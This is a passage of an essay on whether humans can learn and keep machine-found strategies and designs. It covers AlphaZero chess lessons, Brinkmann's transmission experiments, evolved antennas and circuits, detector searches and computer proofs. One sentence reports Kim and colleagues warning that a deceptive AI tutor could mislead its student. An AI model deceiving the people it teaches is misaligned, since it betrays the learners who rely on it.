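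An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. In the 2023 version, the team also rejected correct moves given for the wrong reason. This makes the score a better measure of understanding but leaves more to the researchers' judgement.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
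| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on 8, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. On the concept behind the bishop's detour, the player's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

With so few puzzles, luck could account for a good part of the gain. The player who started lowest gained the most and the one who started highest gained the least, as one would expect if the first scores were partly luck. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance might have shifted the average) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Gains come in whole puzzles, and eight rises, three zeros and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles cannot produce a standard error much below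 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figures, so it is probably still more than luck, but not by a wide margin.

The players' comments were mostly admiring. They called AlphaZero's ideas "clever", "very interesting" and "something new", and one described a plan as useful but "not natural". Another comment, made after seeing the solution, was "very nice idea which is hard to spot". The players recognised the worth of moves they had just failed to find. But they knew the moves came from AlphaZero, and few chess players would expect its moves to be bad.

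Not every comment was favourable, and in the 2023 version one player calls a move of AlphaZero's wrong in practical terms. This may well be fair, because AlphaZero looks for the best move against perfect replies, while people play tired opponents who have little time left. A sacrifice that wins only if the next ten moves are exact is a poor choice for a player who will not find them. The team scored the players' answers against AlphaZero's, which measured how far they had come to agree with the program but did not test whether they would win more games.

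### Learning the concept or learning to expect strange moves

Even if the improvement is real, the players may not have learned the particular concepts. An hour with AlphaZero's solutions might have taught them just that the natural move is usually wrong in these puzzles and that they should look for an unusual one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, known as priming, but argue that grandmasters already search for unobvious moves and so should be less prone to it than weaker players. That is reasonable, but these grandmasters had just missed three quarters of the moves.

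A control group would help settle this. One group could study puzzles on a concept while another studied equally strange AlphaZero moves unrelated to it. If both improved equally, priming would be the better explanation. The team made almost exactly this comparison for the student networks, where random positions from AlphaZero's games helped less than prototypes did. They did not repeat it with the grandmasters, which would have been difficult with only four players.

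The Korean Go data give another reason for caution. Professionals there barely improved in a year and a half of studying AlphaGo's moves, whereas the grandmasters improved after one hour. The way the examples were chosen and grouped may explain the difference, but so may the way improvement was measured. The grandmasters took their test straight after the lesson, on positions chosen to fit it, while the Go players had to recognise for themselves, during a tournament game, that something they had studied applied.

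### Extensions since the grandmaster test

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the test with other players. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) includes the kind of comparison the chess study lacked, but for a different skill. Participants practised on electrical circuits, where the strategy was to choose the most informative examples to learn from, and then took tests in two related areas. Some taught themselves, some received machine-generated explanations, and some received short explanations written by experts. According to the paper's full title, explanations generated by language models "do not yet suffice" for teaching people the strategy.

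Another open question is how general the machine's chess ideas are. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess positions. It examines a different network, which plays without searching ahead and reaches a grandmaster-level rating of 2,750 in ordinary chess. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, it plays closer to amateur level. AlphaZero does search, so it may not share this weakness. Still, some of what looks like a deep principle in a network could be familiarity with common patterns, and a student who learned it would have the same limits.

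Been Kim, the last-named author of the chess study, has since proposed a more interactive way of teaching. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) imagine a version of AlphaZero that can hold a conversation. It would work out what a player already understands, set puzzles slightly beyond that level, and answer questions. The grandmasters in the study saw AlphaZero's lines but could not try their own moves against it to see what went wrong.

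The proposal relies on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's distinction between what learners can do alone and what they can do with guidance. With guidance, grandmasters might learn even the two concepts on which scores fell. But the tutor is hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues expect it to be hard to evaluate, since every conversation would be different and people cannot easily check knowledge that no person has. They also warn that the method depends on a cooperative machine, because a deceptive one could use the conversation to mislead its student.

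## Laboratory tests of whether people keep machine strategies

The grandmasters took their test right after the lesson, so the results do not show whether they kept AlphaZero's ideas or passed them on. Levin Brinkmann of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development has led two experiments on whether people who learn a strategy from a machine pass it on. In the first, from 2022, the machine's influence had vanished by the third player after it. In the second, from August 2026, most groups still had the machine's strategy four generations later.

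### Losing points to win more

Both experiments use the same kind of puzzle. The player moves around a network of places joined by one-way links. Each link adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, and the player tries to collect as many points as possible in a fixed number of moves. This is difficult because the player often has to take a link that loses points to reach the best ones.

Take a small invented network with four places, A to D, where the player starts at A.

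| Link | Points |
|---|---|
| A to B, and B back to A | +20 each |
| A to C | −100 |
| C to D, and D back to C | +140 each |

A cautious player goes back and forth between A and B, gaining 20 points per move. A bolder player loses 100 points moving to C, then goes back and forth between C and D, gaining 140 points per move. They are level at 40 points after two moves, and after eight the bolder player leads by 880 to 160.

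People tend to miss the bold route because they stop thinking about a path once it starts with a large loss. Brinkmann's first team described this with a formula from earlier work by the neuroscientist Quentin Huys and colleagues:

value of a move = points now + (1 − γ) × value of the best continuation,

where γ is the share of the future that the player ignores. In a pilot study, γ was about 0.20 after most moves but 0.45 after a loss of 100. With three moves left in the small network, such a player values the cautious route at 20 + 0.8 × (20 + 0.8 × 20) = 48.8. The bold route comes to −100 + 0.55 × (140 + 0.8 × 140) = 38.6, so the player stays with the cautious one. Someone who ignored only 20% of the future after every move would value the bold route at 101.6 and take it.

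### A gain that faded

In the 2022 experiment reported in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, 177 people played in 1,600 chains of eight players. Each player watched a 15-second replay of the previous player's path, saw its score, and then had 15 seconds to enter a path of eight moves on the same network. In half of the chains, the second player was an algorithm. The researchers did not tell players whether they were watching a person or an algorithm.

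The team tuned the algorithm to score about as well as a human player overall but gave it the opposite bias, so that it ignored half of the future in general but only 5% after a large loss. If its own path scored less than the previous player's, it repeated that player's path. The team also chose the networks so that avoiding losses hurts in half of them and helps in the other half.

In the networks where avoiding losses lowers scores, the player directly after the algorithm gained about 31 points, roughly eight times the 4 points per player gained from copying between people. The second player after it gained about 13 points, which could be due to chance. Later players had no measurable gain, although the researchers had predicted a lasting improvement.

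They then looked at which moves the next player copied. At equal scores, people repeated about 17% fewer of the algorithm's moves than of a human player's (the model's coefficient is −0.189, and e^−0.189 ≈ 0.83). Players did not know which paths came from the algorithm, so prejudice against machines cannot explain the difference. The team attributes it to losses in the algorithm's paths, which people dislike. In the all-human chains, people also copied slightly less from paths with more large losses.

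Loss avoidance can therefore keep people from making a discovery, and it can also make them drop the odd-looking part of one that someone has shown them. This is close to what the objection to human judges predicts. But players did respond to results. A path whose score was one standard deviation higher, a sizeable difference, led the next player to copy about 48% more of its moves.

The evidence that loss avoidance was the cause is incomplete. If it were the only cause, the algorithm should have helped less in networks where avoiding losses is a good strategy, but the analysis found no clear difference between the two kinds of network. The team also points out that a single contribution to such a chain must eventually fade, because any player may lose it and later players cannot recover it from further back. On this view, people's bias only sped up the loss.

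### Fifteen populations with machines

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page describes the 2022 effect as short-lived and mentions further work on how machine-made artifacts might persist. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that work. The researchers recruited 1,155 people and formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half the populations were entirely human, while the other half had three machines among the eight players in the first generation.

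Players now had ten moves and could see only the links out of their current place. The safe strategy was to collect 200 points a move, for at most 2,000. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points, which opened links worth 400 each, for at most 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650. A player using the best strategy was 750 points behind one using the safe strategy after three moves and took the lead only on the seventh.

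The machine players were small neural networks that learned by trial and error. They practised on 1,000 of the task's networks in about five minutes, while people in the first generation practised on six. In training, the machines also settled on the safe strategy first and found the better one only later. Their advantage came mostly from much more practice and from trying losing moves. People's odds of trying a path with three losses were about 70% lower than those of a player moving at random.

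From the second generation on, each person first played two networks alone and saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation. They chose one of these players as a teacher, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. On each of four networks, they watched the teacher's moves, repeated them, tried the network alone and saw how their attempt compared. Finally, they solved four new networks alone, as a demonstration for the next generation.

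Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations found the best strategy. That player wrote, "I tried to keep losing till I see the thinker green line", presumably meaning a thicker line for a higher reward. Another participant dismissed the idea of choosing losses: "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all."

In all 15 mixed populations, people learned the strategy from the machines. Nine populations kept it to the last generation, and six lost it. In an earlier version of the study, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) report that 39.8% of learners in the mixed populations described the strategy in words after watching a teacher, up from 2.7% before. In the human-only populations, 1.9% described it after watching. The researchers did not pass these descriptions on, so each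 generation had to work out the strategy from the moves.

The criterion for keeping the strategy was lenient. A population met it if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points in every generation, so one competent person out of eight was enough. The average lead of the mixed populations over the human-only ones also shrank, from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to 229 in the last, partly because the human-only populations improved.

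The experiment also covered only five generations. All 15 mixed populations had the strategy in the first generation of learners and nine had it three generations later, a loss of about 16% per generation. If that rate continued, about half of the remaining nine would lose it within four more generations. Brinkmann and colleagues expect larger groups to be less likely to lose a strategy, since it survives as long as a few skilled people can still demonstrate it. The world's Go and chess players form a far larger group than the experiment's groups of eight online participants.

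### Why the two results differ

The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, and neither team changed one feature at a time.

| | 2022 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | One assigned predecessor | One of five, chosen by average score |
| Machine | About as good as people, with the opposite bias | Trained until it found the best strategy |
| View of the network | Complete | Only the links from the current place |
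| What learners could reuse | A path on one network | A rule for all networks |
| Time with the teacher | One short replay | Four rounds of watching, repeating and trying |

The chance to choose a teacher is probably an important difference between the 2022 and 2026 experiments. In the 2026 experiment, 86.7% of learners picked the candidate with the highest score, and 90% of first-generation learners picked a machine. They chose before seeing any moves, so the machines' odd-looking play could not put them off picking one. The 2022 players saw only one score, had no other player's score to compare it with, and could react only to the path they were shown.

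The 2025 version of the study includes a computer simulation that isolates this difference. Simulated players in groups of eight could discover a poor, middling or excellent strategy, or copy one from the previous generation. Machines found the excellent strategy a thousand times more easily than people. The machines' discovery spread and lasted when learners copied the best of five candidates, but the benefit almost vanished when they copied someone at random.

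Arithmetic explains much of this. Three of the first eight players are machines, so a learner who copies at random has a three-in-eight chance of copying one. Even with perfect copying, the strategy's expected share would never rise above that, and each failed copy lowers it. A learner who is shown five of the eight players will see at least one machine in 55 cases out of 56. If learners always choose the best player they see, nearly all of them can take up the strategy in one generation.

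Another difference is that only the 2026 players had a general rule worth learning. The 2022 players met both kinds of network in random order, so "accept early losses" would have helped them on some and hurt them on others. The only useful thing they could learn from the algorithm was its path through one particular network, which they never saw again. For the 2026 experiment, the researchers removed the networks where the safe strategy won, about 9% of those they had generated, so a player who learned the rule could do well without remembering any individual path.

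People who copy others do not reliably learn such a rule. Derex and Boyd (2018), in *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort*, found that seeing what others had done both helped and hindered people trying to work out a general rule about unfamiliar problems. Repeated attempts may have helped learners in the 2026 experiment by letting them compare their own result with the teacher's each time.

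A reanalysis of 74 studies of people working with AI systems had similar results. According to the wissen.de article *Max-Planck-Institut*, Julian Berger, Stefan Herzog and colleagues found that only 10 of the studies gave people feedback on their decisions. When people received both feedback and explanations, they and the AI together tended to do better than either alone. When people received explanations without feedback, joint results were clearly worse. None of the 74 studies varied the feedback within one experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

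Choice and visible scores were probably not enough on their own. Before the 2026 experiment, the researchers ran ten rounds of pilot studies, and in most of them people could learn from a mixture of good and mediocre teachers. In the first, which showed the whole network, people failed to repeat the best strategy even after seeing it. In the second, the researchers also wrote the strategy out, and four of ten participants could use or describe it. A simpler version was too easy, since most people learned the strategy but some found it without help. In the last pilot, nine of 20 people imitated it without error.

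People also struggled when the best strategy required an exact number of losses, so in the final version it is best to take a loss whenever one is available. The researchers adjusted the task until the strategy was hard to find but fairly easy to learn, much as the chess team showed the grandmasters only ideas that another network could learn. The experiment shows that people can keep a discovery of this kind, but it doesn't measure how common such discoveries are.

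### Three conditions and AlphaFold

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to change what people do in the long run. The discovery must be hard enough that people would rarely make it themselves. People must be able to learn it and pass it on. Its advantage must also be recognisable, meaning that it visibly succeeds and people pay attention to the success.

A discovery that people could easily have made themselves can still spread, but then the machine has added little. Whether people keep a discovery depends on whether they can learn it and whether they can recognise its advantage, and the experiments suggest that a weakness in either condition can be enough to prevent them from keeping it. The first pilot failed because people could not learn the strategy. In the 2022 experiment, the advantage was small and players had little to compare it with, so it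 was barely recognisable.

Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks better than any person can. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that it has not given researchers new intuitions about how proteins fold, whereas AlphaGo changed how people think about Go. They class AlphaFold as a discovery that people can neither learn nor preserve, and that may leave them dependent on the machine.

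Their evidence shows that people have not learned it yet, which is weaker than the claim that they "cannot learn" it. Nobody seems to have tried teaching biologists in anything like the way the grandmasters were taught. More importantly, AlphaFold does not meet the condition about learning but does meet the one about a recognisable advantage. Researchers can compare a predicted shape with a measured one and use the prediction in their next experiment without knowing how the program produced it. People can keep a discovery by learning the skill themselves, but an open-ended search can also build on a tool that nobody fully understands, as long as it keeps working.

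### From a points game to science

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) announces the beginning of an "age of machine culture". A game that took the typical participant less than 14 minutes is limited evidence for such a broad claim. Players also learned their exact score within moments and shared the same goal, whereas scientists may wait years to learn whether an idea was good and disagree in the meantime about what would count as success.

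The 2026 version of the simulation follows groups of 20 simulated players over 20 generations and varies how well learners can tell good teachers from bad ones. When the scores are very noisy, or learners respond too weakly to differences between them, the best strategy does not spread or last, even though the machines have found it. These results rest on an assumption about people built into the program, so they cannot show how noisy real science is. But they suggest that the success of the mixed populations depended heavily on the scoreboard.

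Another experiment compared a task that has a clear measure of success with one that does not. Infobae's *Funcionalidad vs. belleza* (2026) reports that researchers at Charles University in Prague asked 600 people in the Czech Republic and Cameroon to design small 3D-printed objects. Each group started from the previous group's designs. Objects meant to roll quickly down a ramp became faster with each round, but objects meant to look attractive did not improve. The researchers think this is because people had no common standard of beauty to work towards.

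The ramp results also show that people do not always need a score. The objects became faster whether or not the researchers discarded the slow ones, apparently because people understood why things roll and could improve a design in their heads. People who understand a problem can do without much selection. They need the score most when a machine's solution looks wrong to them, which is the case the objection is about.

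Many researchers don't have even a noisy score when they decide what to work on. Learners in the 2026 experiment saw all ten of their teacher's moves, so anyone whose teacher used the best strategy saw the early losses lead to the 400-point links. Someone deciding whether to build on an unfinished line of research is like a learner who has seen only the first three moves. At that stage, a player using the best strategy has −150 points and a cautious player has 600. Neither experiment asked anyone to choose between the two strategies at that point.

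## Machine-designed devices that engineers cannot explain

The players in Brinkmann's experiments had to learn the machines' strategy before they could use it, but engineers can often use a machine's design without understanding it. An engineer can attach an antenna to a satellite without knowing why the wire bends where it does, as long as the antenna has passed its tests. Since the 1990s, computer searches have produced several devices that people accepted because a measurement or simulation showed that they worked, much as mathematicians can accept a proof because a program has checked it.

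### A circuit with unconnected cells

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells that a computer can rewire. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes his search, which covered a 10-by-10 corner of cells whose wiring can be encoded in 1,800 bits.

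The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock or an external timing component, but Thompson allowed neither. Without them the task was hard, because each cell reacts in under 5 nanoseconds and one cycle of the slower tone lasts more than 200,000 times as long.

Thompson started with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and gave the circuit a score:

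score ∝ |k₁ Σ V(1 kHz bursts) − k₂ Σ V(10 kHz bursts)|,

where V is the output voltage added up over a burst. The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal, and Thompson set them so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero. Better circuits then had more offspring, with random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson then traced every path that could lead to the output, which left only about half the cells. Next, a program fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and undid the change whenever performance dropped. The circuit needed only 32 cells, including some with no connected path to the output. Fixing one of these badly degraded the circuit, although no other cell used its output. Two live connections did pass through that cell, which makes the effect slightly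 less mysterious. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

He also explains why the circuit is so hard to read. Human designers divide a system into parts they can understand separately, and they limit how those parts affect one another. The search had no such rule, so it used the logic gates as analogue components and let them interact freely. The circuit's obscurity is therefore weak evidence that it is advanced. Distinguishing two tones is not a superhuman task, and the circuit is hard to read because it lacks the structure that engineers normally add for their own benefit.

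There was no human design to compare the circuit with. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed much more silicon, but admitted that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong.

The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked across the 10 °C range present during evolution, but its output became unsteady at 23.5 °C and 43.0 °C. When Thompson loaded it into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new location, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He expected similar trouble on a second chip, and proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

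### NASA's evolved antenna

*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) presents an evolved antenna design for a mission of three small satellites. The team used two evolutionary algorithms. One evolved branching sets of instructions for building an antenna, and the other evolved lists of numbers describing one. Both scored candidates against the mission's requirements.

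The mission's contractor had designed a four-wire helical antenna by hand. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues built the best antenna from each of the two algorithms to compare with it, and Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that both outperformed the helix in tests. The evolved antennas were better than one professional's design, but another engineer might have matched them.

The requirements then changed because a different launch vehicle would put the satellites into a much lower orbit, as Lohn, Linden and colleagues explain in *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* (2005). The team made small changes to the algorithms, mostly to the scoring, and ran them again. Within a month it had designed, built and tested two new antennas, NASA Tech Briefs reports, and one of these designs flew. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006, according to *Computer-Automated Evolution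 of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, and the antennas were apparently the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

Engineers can calculate how any bent wire radiates, so the antenna involves no unknown physics. The calculation predicts how the whole antenna will perform but doesn't explain why each bend is there. An engineer who knew the reasons might have adapted the old antenna to the new orbit. The NASA team instead reran its search for the new requirements, which worked well because the team could state them precisely and test the result.

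A measurement can show that a device works, but not which of its ideas will carry over to another problem. It tests the device as a whole, so it does not distinguish a clever feature from a useless one. This hardly matters when the goal is a working antenna for a satellite, but it matters a great deal to someone choosing what to build on, because they may need only one part of the design.

### Radio chips with arbitrary-looking metal

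Wireless chips contain patterns of flat metal that guide, combine and filter radio signals. Engineers usually start from a familiar pattern and adjust its dimensions. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton starts from the required behaviour and searches through nearly arbitrary patterns for one that produces it. Simulating the electromagnetic field of every candidate would take too long, so the group trained a neural network to predict each pattern's scattering parameters, which describe how much of a signal the pattern reflects or passes on at each frequency.

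*Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) presents an amplifier whose output network is "seemingly arbitrary-looking". The amplifier covers frequencies from 30 to 94 GHz, delivers roughly 47 to 89 milliwatts, and is 16 to 24.7% efficient.

Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) says a Princeton group's designs often defy intuition while outperforming traditional chips. The article is the university's own announcement of a grant of nearly $10 million, and it gives no figures for the comparison. MathWorks' *Can AI create better wireless chip designs than humans?* reproduces a Princeton photograph of one such chip, so the group has at least had such designs made. MathWorks, which sells engineering software, calls the designs "next to impossible" for humans to understand.

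That may be too pessimistic. In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Surrey used a similar method, then examined the electric fields inside the resulting filter. The filter is a grid of 13 by 13 squares, each either metal or empty, which allows about 7 × 10⁵⁰ patterns. A neural network predicted how patterns would behave, and a genetic algorithm searched for one that passed low frequencies and blocked high ones. The filter they built closely matched the simulation. It passes signals up to 7 GHz and blocks at least 99% of the power above 9.5 GHz.

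Engineers normally test such a filter only at its input and output. Zhou and colleagues moved a tiny, mostly glass probe over the surface to map the electric field. At frequencies the filter passes, the field followed a continuous metal path, bordered by a gap one square wide, from input to output, much as it would in an ordinary transmission line. Standing waves appeared near the cut-off frequency, and above it the energy stayed close to the input. Both effects somewhat resemble the behaviour of a conventional filter made of coupled lines.

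This explanation of one fairly simple filter is partial, and much of it is based on resemblance. But it gives engineers features to try in other designs, such as the gap around the path, which may slow the wave and so help keep the filter small. It also suggests that some designs seem inexplicable mainly because people have looked only at their inputs and outputs.

Engineers may also have some choice over how obscure a design is. An online index of chip-design papers, *Princeton University*, lists a 2026 method from Sengupta's group for designing amplifiers that lets users set the style anywhere from "classical" to "non-intuitive". Comparing amplifiers across that range would show how much performance the odd-looking designs add.

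### Better detectors in simulation

Gravitational-wave detectors are a harder test of whether people can extract reusable ideas, because experts have refined their designs for decades. LIGO, the American observatory, splits a laser beam between two perpendicular arms, each 4 kilometres long. A passing gravitational wave changes the arms' relative length very slightly, and the returning light reveals the change. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a computer to search for better layouts. Just ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts, not counting different distances or reflectivities.

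They made the search manageable with a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors, in which almost everything is adjustable. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes it, so a program can move from one layout to another by changing settings. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings. The program searched for designs with high sensitivity across a chosen band of frequencies and penalized those that put too much light through a component or onto a light sensor. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

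Krenn and colleagues compared the new layouts with Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current detectors. They retuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each band, so that a new layout would not outperform Voyager merely because it had better settings. The figures below are the largest gains in each band.

| Target | Gain over original Voyager | Gain over retuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband, 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8 | 4.2 |
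| Early black holes, 10–30 Hz | 9.5 | 2.2 |
| Supernovae, 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| After neutron-star mergers, 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0 | 5.3 |

The retuning mattered, especially for early black holes, where it removed most of the apparent advantage. The average gains can also be much smaller than the largest ones. The average was only 1.6 for supernovae and 4.1 for neutron-star mergers. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers 4.1³ ≈ 69 times as much space, so it could observe roughly 69 times as many mergers.

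All of this is simulated, and the main comparison left out thermal noise, the tiny random motion of warm materials. When Krenn and colleagues calculated this noise for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high, so they reworked those designs with longer optical cavities. The broadband design would still need better mirror coatings to reach its full advantage at low frequencies.

### Which ideas carry over

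Krenn and colleagues simplified three of the best designs until they could explain how they worked. A program first removed components that hardly affected sensitivity, and the researchers did the rest by hand. To simplify the neutron-star design, they accepted half the sensitivity of the original, so the version they could explain was weaker than the one that had earned the top score.

Krenn and colleagues found one unusual feature in the vast majority of the designs they examined. LIGO feeds both arms from one laser through a beam splitter, whereas these designs feed each arm separately and place a beam splitter at the corner where the arms meet. When the researchers replaced this feature with Voyager's arrangement in the broadband design, the optical response stayed the same, so the feature was not responsible for the design's better response. It does allow two 36-watt lasers to replace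 one 152-watt laser and leaves one less quantity to control, but a total score could not have separated these advantages from the better response.

The supernova design gains much more from another idea, which is to use mirrors so light that the laser beam moves them. They weigh only 10 grams, and their movement in turn alters the beam. Krenn and colleagues repeated the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light cannot move. They found that the light's pressure amplified the signal about a thousandfold while raising the noise only a little. The neutron-star design also uses 10-gram mirrors, for a different range of frequencies, which is some evidence that the idea applies beyond the supernova design.

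Physicists already knew much of this. They had applied the same effect, called an optical spring, to LIGO's standard layout. Krenn and colleagues call their version a new generalisation, and connect the corner beam splitter to an older proposal by Ronald Drever, one of LIGO's founders. Familiar ideas presumably made the designs easier to explain. Even so, people extracted parts from layouts they had not invented and worked out what several of those parts contribute.

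The evidence that these ideas carry over still comes from one simulator, which can mislead. When Krenn and colleagues checked sensitivity at too few frequencies, the search produced designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. They moved to 100 frequencies per band to prevent this. They noticed the problem because they knew what a sensible curve looks like, but they might have missed a subtler flaw in the simulator.

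Thompson's search tested circuits on real silicon, so it could not exploit a mistake in a simulation, but it could come to depend on one patch of that silicon. In both cases, engineers cannot tell from the score alone whether a design relies on a general principle or on a quirk of the simulation or chip. An explanation identifies what the device relies on, so engineers can check whether the next chip has it. Without one, they can only test the device under more varied conditions. Krenn and colleagues did some of this testing by randomly changing all the settings of their three designs by up to about 0.1% and readjusting the ones an operator could control. The detectors' sensitivity fell, though they judge the designs "not unreasonably sensitive" to such changes.

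Later work has made the search faster but still relies on simulation. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, trained a neural network to imitate the simulator, then checked its best designs in the simulator itself. This check catches the network's mistakes but not the simulator's. *ADAPT for Science* (2026) also scores detector designs with a simulator.

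Faster searches will leave more designs to explain. Klimesch and Krenn argue in a talk abstract, *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, that new interpretability tools "will be essential" for understanding and exploiting such designs. Krenn's team has published all its winning layouts in an online "zoo", where other physicists can look for ideas. The team's paper gives their number as 50 in some places and 59 in others, and explains three in detail.

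Choosing which layouts to publish required little judgement about their ideas, because a layout qualified for the zoo by beating retuned Voyager. This rule has the weakness that Picbreeder's ratings revealed. It would exclude a layout that scored slightly below Voyager, even if that layout contained the most useful idea of all.

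## Computer proofs too long to read, 1976 to 2016

The physicists who searched for better gravitational-wave detectors could not be sure that a design would work outside their simulator. Mathematics offers a stronger test, because a theorem with a valid proof is true no matter who or what found the proof. Between 1976 and 2016, computers helped settle four well-known problems with proofs that people either could not read in full or could not follow at first. Mathematicians accepted all four proofs, but learned much more from some than from others.

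### What mathematicians want besides certainty

William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, argues in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' real product is human understanding, and that certainty is only part of what they are after. He notes that people new to computers may print out the first 10,000 primes, then discover that they have no use for the list because they wanted to understand something. Similarly, he thinks the first famous computer proof, of the four-colour theorem, was controversial because people wanted to know why the theorem was true, not because many of them doubted it.

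Thurston's best evidence comes from his own career. As a young man he proved a string of striking theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published them in a dense style that assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field. Thurston believes that plenty of good questions remained, and that people left partly because his proofs were hard to learn from and partly because they saw little credit left to win. If he is right, even correct theorems by a human can do little to help later research when nobody else can pick up the ideas behind them.

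Thurston was also defending himself, which *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) says readers often forget. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited his work as an example of speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they praise his essay but object that it draws attention away from the written record, where proofs are supposed to make results reliable. A computer proof can be very reliable and still give Thurston almost nothing he wants.

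### Four colours

In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof in *Every planar map is four colorable* (1976).

Appel and Haken describe the strategy in a later account for general readers. If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. The strategy is to find a list of small arrangements of countries, called configurations, such that every map contains at least one of them but the smallest five-colour map can contain none. Such a list shows that the smallest five-colour map cannot exist, so no map needs five colours.

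People can follow the method for finding configurations that every map contains. Each country with k neighbours gets a charge of 6 − k. If exactly three countries meet at every corner of the map, the charges add up to 12. Earlier work had shown that every country in the smallest map needing five colours would have at least five neighbours, so only countries with exactly five start with a positive charge. Each of these countries then gives 1/5 of a unit of charge to every neighbour that has seven or more neighbours.

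- A country with five neighbours gives away its whole charge unless one of those neighbours has only five or six neighbours itself.
- A country with seven neighbours starts at −1, so it becomes positive only if at least six of them have five neighbours. Two of those six must then border each other.
- A country with eight neighbours starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5, so it stays negative. Larger countries do too.

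The total is still 12, so some country must end up positive. Every such map therefore contains a country with five neighbours next to one with five or six.

This list is too simple, because nobody can show that the smallest five-colour map lacks these two configurations. Appel and Haken needed much more elaborate rules for moving charge, which they adjusted about 500 times. Their final list had 1,482 configurations. To exclude a configuration, a computer checks every way of colouring the ring of countries around it. A ring of 14 countries, the largest they needed, has nearly 200,000 colourings, even when colourings that differ only by swapping colours count as one. In *the four color theorem*, Lipton (2009) writes that it seems impossible for a person to check even one configuration. The work took 1,200 hours on three computers.

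An earlier program for moving charge had surprised its makers by combining the tricks they had given it into strategies that were often cleverer than theirs. They could judge these strategies because they had designed the output to be checked by hand. They later dropped the program and worked out the final charge rules by hand, because this made the rules easier to change.

The journal's referees checked the charge argument from Appel and Haken's notes and tested the configurations with an independent program. A few years later Ulrich Schmidt, at Aachen, found a mistake that people had made in the charge argument, the part of the proof they could read. Appel and Haken corrected it in a 1989 book. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996) announced a simpler proof in *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem*, though it still needed a computer.

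Graph theorists have since used the charge method on many other colouring problems, so the readable half of the proof did help later research. They have learned less from the computer's half. Cook, in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, writes that everyone accepts the theorem but nobody has a proof that shows why four colours are enough.

### Tymoczko's objection

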